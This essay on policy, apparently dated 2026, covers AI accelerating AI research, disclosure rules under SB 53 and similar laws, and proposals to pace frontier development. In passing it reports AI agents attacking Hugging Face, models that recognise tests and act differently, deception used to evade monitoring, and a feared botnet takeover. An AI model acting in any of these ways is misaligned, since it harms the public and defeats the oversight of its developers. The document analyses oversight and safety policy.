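AI that speeds up research could make a short lead matter more, even if followers stay the same number of months behind. Suppose a follower does everything the leader did, exactly three months later. If an "old month" is the progress a lab made in a month before AI helped, the leader begins three old months ahead in capability.

Now suppose AI doubles the leader's speed, then doubles it again every six months, and the follower gets each doubling three months later.

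| Months since the leader's first speed-up | Leader's progress, in old months | Follower's progress, in old months | Gap in capability | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 3 months |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 months |
| 12 | 36 | 24 | 12 | 3 months |
| 18 | 84 | 60 | 24 | 3 months |

After a year and a half, the follower is still only three months behind the leader, but those three months now represent as much progress as two years did at the original pace. The gap in progress is always three months' work at the leader's current speed, so it keeps growing only if research keeps speeding up. If research doubled in speed once and stayed there, the gap would grow from three months of progress at the original pace to six, then stop growing. It would shrink again if progress hit a limit.

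A three-month lead might be long enough for some of the uses Forethought worries about, but it is much too short to build an army of robots.

The example assumes that both labs move equally fast once they reach the same level. If the follower instead has fewer chips and moves at 80 percent of the leader's speed, a stretch that takes the leader 12 months takes the follower 15, and the gap doubles from three months to six. If the follower learns from the leader's work and moves 25 percent faster than the leader did, it needs only 9.6 months and finishes less than three weeks behind. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on whether computing power or shared knowledge has the larger effect.

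### Anthropic's evidence that AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of about May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code being added to the company's main codebase. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic admits that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

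In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that the company's Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions, producing eight times as much code implied that researchers were more than twice as productive, but some colleagues disagreed. People are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, so I would not rely heavily on the poll.

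Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment. It deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. In April 2026, another Claude model that could see how each investigation had turned out preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of the previous November. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20 percent of the time. Claude was becoming useful for catching mistakes, which is much less than being able to run the research.

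Speeding up part of a job also has a limited effect on the whole. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher can get at most twice as much done. Anthropic had already run into this problem, because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

### METR's measurement, and what it leaves open

In its investigation at Anthropic, METR measured how fast the company's models were improving, rather than the effort behind them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They estimated that the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1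 to 2.9.

When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the scores of Anthropic's older models were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. These explanations have different implications for whether Anthropic is pulling away, and the public data do not show which is right.

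METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. It had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models as the explanation, as Lorica reports. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. He uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

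(labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If AI makes labor four times as productive and nothing else changes, progress is about 2.1 times as fast. If the lab also quadruples its computing power for research, progress is four times as fast, and roughly half of the gain comes from the added computing power. Tadepalli argues that a lab with more productive researchers would have good reason to buy more chips, and puts AI's share of the speed-up below 50 percent.

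Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a similar model but reaches a much more alarming view. For better software to double the pace of overall progress, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Because labor and experiments matter about equally, labor must then rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra estimates that the necessary gain in labor is now about tenfold. Staff at Anthropic informally report a gain of about twelvefold. She thinks that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

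Cotra and Tadepalli disagree mostly about how much of the extra work came from chips. If Cotra is right, the lab with the best AI could pull further ahead by using it. If Tadepalli is right, a richer competitor can buy much of the same speed-up, and a regulator could slow the process by limiting computing power for research.

Anthropic's statements moved in the same direction as METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace, if AI is plausibly the cause. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors in its filing for a stock market listing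 that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, though Cotra thinks it already had.

### Google's different answer

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in October and did not find it. AI wrote most of its production code, but the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to extra computing power and organizational investment.

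In an interview published by The News International on November 29 (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026), Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. His statement and the October report may cover different periods, since Google released several models after the report. He may also have meant only that AI helps to build its successors, which can be true without any measurable change in the overall pace. I would give more weight to the October finding because it is based on measurements, though it may already be out of date.

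The October finding is some evidence against the idea that faster AI research will let one lab pull ahead of the others. Google went from tenth place to first at about the time it found no significant speed-up from AI, while METR measured a doubling at Anthropic. Money, chips and better organization were apparently enough to close the gap. This could change if Anthropic's speed-up continues, because it began only a year earlier and has had little time to compound.

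### How many labs can afford to keep up

Anthropic expects that if AI takes over nearly all the research, its pace will depend entirely on how much computing power is available and how quickly the AI finds ways to use it better. Labs with similar models but fewer chips would then fall behind, like the follower at 80 percent speed. In 2018, Karpathy feared this would happen to OpenAI.

Forethought estimates that the cost of a frontier model rises by a factor of 2.5 each year, which implies a nearly hundredfold increase in five years. Very few companies could pay for that. Revenue from customers helps, but it has been growing much faster at some labs than others. Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue is growing three to four times a year and Anthropic's ten times. If two labs started with equal revenue and grew at those rates, one would have about three times as much as the other after a year.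 A lab with slightly better models could therefore end up with far more chips.

Tenfold annual growth can't go on for long. Two more years of it would take Anthropic's annualized revenue from $81 billion to $8.1 trillion, around a quarter of the present size of the American economy. Shortages of chips and electricity may limit growth sooner, and they would slow the leader along with everyone else.

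Money alone does not put a lab at the front, either. Meta can afford the chips but is still well behind. In September its best model was five points behind the leaders. In November the standard version of its new model, Muse Wonder, scored 44, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

On this evidence, perhaps three or four labs will most likely stay within a few months of one another and pull further ahead of everyone else. They could then check one another's power to some extent, as OpenAI's founders hoped. People outside the group would have to rely on what those companies choose to sell or on downloadable models. The best downloadable models come from a Chinese company that may not always give them away.

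## What the law lets the public see inside a lab

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers to publish how they manage the worst risks of their models and to give the state some information about models they have not released. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

### What developers must publish

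*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the full text of the law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue.

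A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company tests for dangerous abilities, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights from thieves and insiders. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house, and how it handles the risk that a model used in-house will get around human oversight.

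The law sets no minimum standard for any of this. A company breaks the law if it breaks its own promises, so a company that promises less takes on less legal risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has tested this part of the law with a complaint against OpenAI. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models. If the complaint is right, OpenAI might have avoided the violation by making a less specific commitment.

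Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role outsiders played in them. This is the most informative document the public gets, but it is due only when the company "deploys" the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Using the model internally or sharing it with an outside evaluator doesn't count.

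### What only the state gets to see

A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from the use of its internal models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law.

An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Late amendments dropped that requirement, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

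The definition of catastrophic risk limits what the summaries have to cover. A risk counts only if it involves a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A model that follows its owner's instructions and helps them gain political power may do none of these things. The law therefore covers loss of control and some kinds of misuse, but largely leaves out the coups that Forethought fears.

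### Incidents and whistleblowers

Frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
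- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to bring out such behavior

If a foreign government copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this rule. This is a serious gap because METR considers theft the hardest to remove of the risks an internal model poses.

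OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face exposed another gap in the law. The state said the attack fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who leads the state assembly's privacy committee, says only that it is unclear whether that attack or any other incident of the past year was reportable. The uncertainty probably comes from the rule on deception, which depends on how much an event raises the risk of a catastrophe. The company makes that judgment first, and it may be the only one to do so if it decides not to report.

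Employees are a second source of information. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows in court that making the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Directors do not get to see complaints about themselves.

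These protections are strong but apply to few people. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, which leaves out many of the engineers who might notice something wrong. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they report a violation, but many dangerous things a lab could do with an internal model would not break any law.

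Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic currently takes in that much revenue in about six and a half minutes. Repeated violations could cost more, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity, but the fine itself would not deter a company that thought it was about to reach AGI first.

### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a large developer trains a model far stronger than any on the market and uses it only for its own research. Under SB 53, this is what others would learn:

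| Event | What the state learns | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Training begins | Nothing | Nothing |
| Researchers start using the model | Nothing at first | Nothing, unless the company materially changes its framework |
| The next summary is due, normally within three months | The company's summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Nothing |
| The model deceives the company in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | A report within 15 days | At most an anonymous entry in a yearly report |
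| Thieves copy the weights and nobody is hurt | Nothing under the incident rule | Nothing |
| The company sells the model | The published risk summary | The same summary |

Even the quarterly summary may reveal little. The law does not require the summary to state how capable the model is, how far ahead of public models it is, or how much of the company's research it does. SB 53 requires the lab's opinion of the risk, whereas Altman proposed in 2015 that labs periodically show a regulator what their systems could do.

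Three months is also a long time if AI is speeding up research. In Davidson's scenario, progress averages nine times the usual pace. At that rate, a lab could make 27 months of ordinary progress between summaries.

A company that sells nothing until it reaches superintelligence, as Sutskever's lab planned to do, could escape most of the duties. Without revenue or a rich affiliate, it would not be a "large" developer, even if it had billions of dollars from investors. It would still have to report critical incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers. The revenue test reasonably spares small businesses, but it also exempts the kind of company that most resembles this example.

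### The first year

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate AI too early, but they may act too late if they wait for proof. The law is supposed to produce the missing evidence. It relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the companies' claims.

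The study treats the law as a critical first step. It says California still needs more people and organizations that can evaluate AI, must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and has no answer yet to recursive self-improvement. These are large gaps for anyone worried about a lab racing ahead in private.

Verification is the weakest part of SB 53. The law gives the state "no systematic way to verify compliance", according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). ARI, an advocacy group, expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) likewise finds no requirement for independent audits and no dedicated regulator. An official who receives a summary cannot tell from it whether the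 company left something out. Even METR's researchers, working inside Anthropic, reached only an uncertain answer about how fast the company's models were improving.

Independent evaluators are also hard to find and keep, as DeepMind complained a decade ago. Since working on the Carnegie study, one contributor has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Another contributor joined the Office of Emergency Services, which badly needs such people.

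California has begun to build a supply of AI auditors. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that SB 813 creates a class of government-approved verifiers but doesn't require any lab to use them. A second law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029, with rules on independence. Auditors may still depend on the company they investigate. OpenAI gave METR free use of about $400,000 worth of its models to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Those models came from the same family as the ones that had carried out the attack. A public inspector should have its own budget and a choice of tools, although this case doesn't show that METR got anything wrong.

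### Internal use in New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences minor but meaningful. New York will also receive confidential summaries of the risks of internal use. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies. The law takes effect in January 2027. It will let officials find out about incidents sooner, but it gives them no general power to stop a lab from using a model internally.

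The European Union's AI Act is much stricter about models that companies sell. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will need more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose models promise to give the EU's AI Office a detailed safety report around the time of release. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations and order a company to withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or about $2.4 billion for a company with Anthropic's revenue.

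EU law may be weaker than California's for a model that stays inside the lab. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A lab that never meant to sell its best model could argue that it had no obligations to the Commission, and an order to withdraw the model from sale would have no effect because it was never on sale. If the lab later sold a descendant of the model, the Commission could ask how that descendant was made, but the lab would already have used the internal model.

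### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

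1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

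The accord improves on SB 53 by calling for an outside audit and by covering training, so it applies even to models that are never released to the public. However, the auditors report to the company's board, not to a public body. A board committee could be a useful check on a chief executive, but its members would answer to the shareholders, much as Google's review council answers to Google.

The accord is not legally binding and creates no regulatory requirements, though it allows that Congress might eventually turn the measures into law. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." California's SB 53 might unintentionally give the promises a little force, because it forbids frontier developers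 to make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A lab that falsely claimed to have all four layers in place might be liable under that law.

### Proposals in Congress and California

Federal policy could weaken oversight of AI labs in some ways and strengthen it in others. The White House has proposed legislation that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), but Congress has not enacted it. An executive order of June 2, summarized in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models. Officials could use these tests to learn what a lab's best model can do, if the lab lets them test it, but voters would not see the results.

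Hassabis wants a standards body inside the US government, which could hire the specialists that California lacks and examine models confidentially. Its value would depend on whether it could demand access to internal models and forbid their use, because a body that only wrote standards would leave the labs to decide whether to use them. The White House opposes new regulators, so such a body is unlikely for now. Amodei has proposed his own legislation.

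The strongest federal bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A list of precursor traits does raise that concern, and it is a fair one, since today's models already have many abilities that lawmakers would once have considered advanced. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

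California may move faster. In early December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a similar shutdown requirement in 2024, but his administration now recommends such a requirement. A second bill, SB 27, would limit the share of computing power that labs can spend on AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). Mowshowitz endorses both bills, though he says that a year ago he would have feared clumsy enforcement of SB 27. The bill's waiting period resembles Patel's and would be the first of these rules to apply directly to the model in the example above.

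Moses notes that new California laws usually take effect the following January. A bill passed in 2027 would therefore normally apply from 2028, and Amodei thinks powerful AI may already exist by then. A two-thirds vote could bring the bill into force immediately.

### Three objections to disclosure

Companies worry that what they tell a government will reach competitors or foreign spies. SB 53 addresses much of this concern by letting them redact public documents and by keeping the internal summaries confidential. The summaries also contain judgments about risk, not the methods a rival would want to copy. But stronger oversight would require more sensitive information, and a state emergency office is an easier target than a lab with a billion-dollar security budget. This risk is a better reason to protect the information well, and to let inspectors see some of it only inside the lab, than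 to collect nothing, since labs already share secrets with cloud providers, auditors and investors.

A second complaint is that each state could impose its own rules. So far the states have mostly copied one another. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three states with laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. SB 53 also lets companies report incidents under a federal rule instead of the state's, if California accepts the federal rule as at least equally strict. The complaint will be stronger if AB 1 and SB 27 pass, because California's rules would then go much further than other states'. A single federal law would solve the problem, but one that copied SB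 53 and banned anything stricter would preserve SB 53's gaps.

Rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors that cannot afford the lawyers. OpenAI opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The present law gives little support to the suspicion that OpenAI wants to burden its rivals, because it exempts start-ups with less than $500 million in revenue from its most expensive duties. Mandatory audits would be a greater burden. If each cost $400,000, as much as the computing METR used, the expense would be negligible for OpenAI but might matter to a small lab. The state could pay for small labs' audits, or require audits only for models near the frontier.

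### What each law allows

For a powerful model that a lab uses only internally, the main laws and proposals compare as follows on the powers to see, to judge and to stop:

| Instrument | See | Judge | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Weak: confidential summaries and a few kinds of incident | Weak: no audits or dedicated regulator | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Weak, but with faster incident reports | Slightly better: a dedicated office | None |
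| EU AI Act (in force) | Weak for a model the lab never sells | Weak for such a model, strong for others | Little or none for such a model |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | None for the public | Private auditors and directors | Only the company itself |
| AB 1 (proposed) | Better: more incidents to report | The agency would have to decide what is an emergency | Emergency shutdown |
| Sanders and Casar's bill (proposed) | Potentially strong, through a new department | Potentially strong | Strong: a ban |

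The shutdown power in AB 1 would be the biggest change in American law, but the state could use it only against a model it knew about. Requiring labs to report each new internal model and its test results before they use the model would burden them little and give the agency a chance to act in time.

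## The 2026 attempts to slow the race and let inspectors in

No law in force in late 2026 limits how fast a lab may improve its models. Some of the people who run the labs have asked for a limit. Dario Amodei published two essays, eleven weeks apart, on how to slow AI down, and Anthropic has begun to follow parts of his plan.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In January Amodei wanted only limited rules until stronger evidence of danger appeared, but by June he thought some had. He wrote that month that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model skilled at finding software flaws, proved that AI models were now "tools of global and national strategic consequence". He expected biological risks to follow soon, and thought serious risks from AI acting on its own might come not long after.

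On September 12 he went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that as well as investing in safety, labs had to limit how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. He called this "pacing". He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and thought every lab should act as if it had caused the attack itself. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

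METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which supports the first of these concerns, though Google found no such change in its own work. The botnet forecast is much more speculative, because it concerns AI that does not exist yet.

Amodei had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he thought researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, however, misbehave in ways researchers can study. He thought that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

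His plan has three steps, which labs and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every lab gives outside inspectors continuing access close to an employee's. They check whether the lab keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
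3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, inspection, and asked governments to require it of the other labs. Starting with inspection makes sense because a lab has little reason to slow down in return for a promise nobody can check.

### The employees' letter and the first replies

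Employees of frontier labs had already called for pacing in an open letter. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, on what the letter meant. Eth compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until someone knows how to turn the engine off. He thought almost all the signatories wanted better chatbots, doctors and science, but not superintelligence in 2027. Another commenter sympathized but had no idea how anyone would measure the speed limit.

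Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, according to Parekh. Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the labs their chips, disagreed, and officials in Washington then called the whole thing a hoax. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers elsewhere had mixed reactions.

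Musk's support was a surprise, because a few months earlier Scientific American had quoted someone who doubted that a slowdown could work and said that "Elon Musk would never slow down." But endorsing an essay doesn't commit anyone to act, so the support showed only that these men were willing to agree with it publicly.

### Five principles for a law

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on November 30. It outlines a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

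1. **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab has to admit them.
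4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A lab waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait starts at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency can lengthen it.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Once models pass certain levels of capability, a lab may not train or deploy them without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first two principles would fill the largest gap in California's SB 53. A lab would have to assess a powerful model's risks before training it, even if it never meant to sell the model, and an agency could forbid the model's use. Amodei also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and opposes any rule that would protect a company from liability just because it complied with the legislation.

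The waiting period resembles Dwarkesh Patel's rule, but a lab would not have to release the model to the public. Its weak point is the phrase "significantly greater capabilities". A lab could train ten models in a row, each only slightly better than the one before, and claim that none of them had to wait. annawang's version addresses this well by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so small improvements add up until the rule applies.

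The fifth principle requires someone to judge whether safety has kept up with capability. The AI Futures Project doubts this would work and would rather cap the computing power labs spend on AI research. A cap is cruder, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can measure alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group says that contested judgments about blocking a model are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. It still wants the government to be able to block models, since the alternative is to trust the companies.

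Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay on the same day. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), they proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with the limits changing over time. To try to make such limits measurable, OpenAI has suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is ordinarily a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

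### What Anthropic did on its own

Anthropic took several steps without waiting for a law. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November until at least January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on security and alignment was unsatisfactory. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security staff may use it during that time. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

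Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei describes the voluntary measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

He wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial in a race" between companies this close together, as quoted in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose about 7 percent when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have thought the delay would cost the company little, or they may have been reacting to rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

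### How much time these steps gain

The AI Futures Project put the measures into its computer model of AI progress. It estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's researchers can keep working with their existing models, so the delay removes only one driver of progress. Losing two to three days in six weeks is equivalent to slowing research by about 6 percent during that time.

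The waiting period matters more because it applies to every new AI model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate how the waiting period would affect when superintelligence arrives. The first two columns of results below come from the AI Futures Project and the last from Gould and Bostock.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
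|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

It may seem odd that a 60-day wait could cause a 126-day delay. A much simpler model than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose a lab's progress is proportional to the capability, *A*, of the AI its researchers use, and a rule makes them use the AI of *w* months ago. Then

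d*A*/d*t* = *g* × *A*(*t* − *w*)

Capability still grows exponentially, but at a lower rate *r*, where

*r* = *g* × exp(−*rw*)

If capability doubles every six months without a wait, a two-month wait stretches each doubling to about 7.3 months. After three doublings, the lab is nearly four months behind where it would have been. The delay is limited because researchers keep working with a model that is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock give the same reason for their result.

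All these delays are much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. In the simple example, gaining one year over three doublings would require a wait of about seven months. The AI Futures Project has separately suggested a rule allowing only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.

These figures are uncertain, and the estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The figures also measure only time. Anthropic could use six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, which might matter more than three days of delay. But gaining a few months would be of limited use if the forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) are right. All the forecasters expect that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be able to do AI research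 without human researchers sometime in 2027.

A lab that slows down alone risks a lot for little benefit. The labs are so close together that a six-week delay could lose Anthropic its lead while giving the rest of the world only a few extra days.

### What inspectors can see

METR had objected in 2025 to testing models only just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test at that stage could have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Models also increasingly recognize tests, so they may behave differently in a test than in real work.

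Much of the danger also depends on how the lab handles a model, as METR noted in its frontier risk report of May 2026. An evaluator who has only the model can't find out whether the lab monitors every use of it, or what managers do when the monitors find something alarming, but someone who works inside the lab might.

Anthropic let METR's researchers in that autumn but heavily redacted their evidence. OpenAI began its own program on November 16, when it signed agreements with the outside groups METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff work on site at OpenAI. They review the company's internal tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation to see how well the tests capture what the models do.

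Apollo's project is more ambitious. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), to look for attempts by models to subvert the controls on them or the alignment of their successors. They plan to examine whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can bring them out, whether they happen during internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect them.

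Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the final report, so without this right, readers might mistake a narrow inspection for a thorough one.

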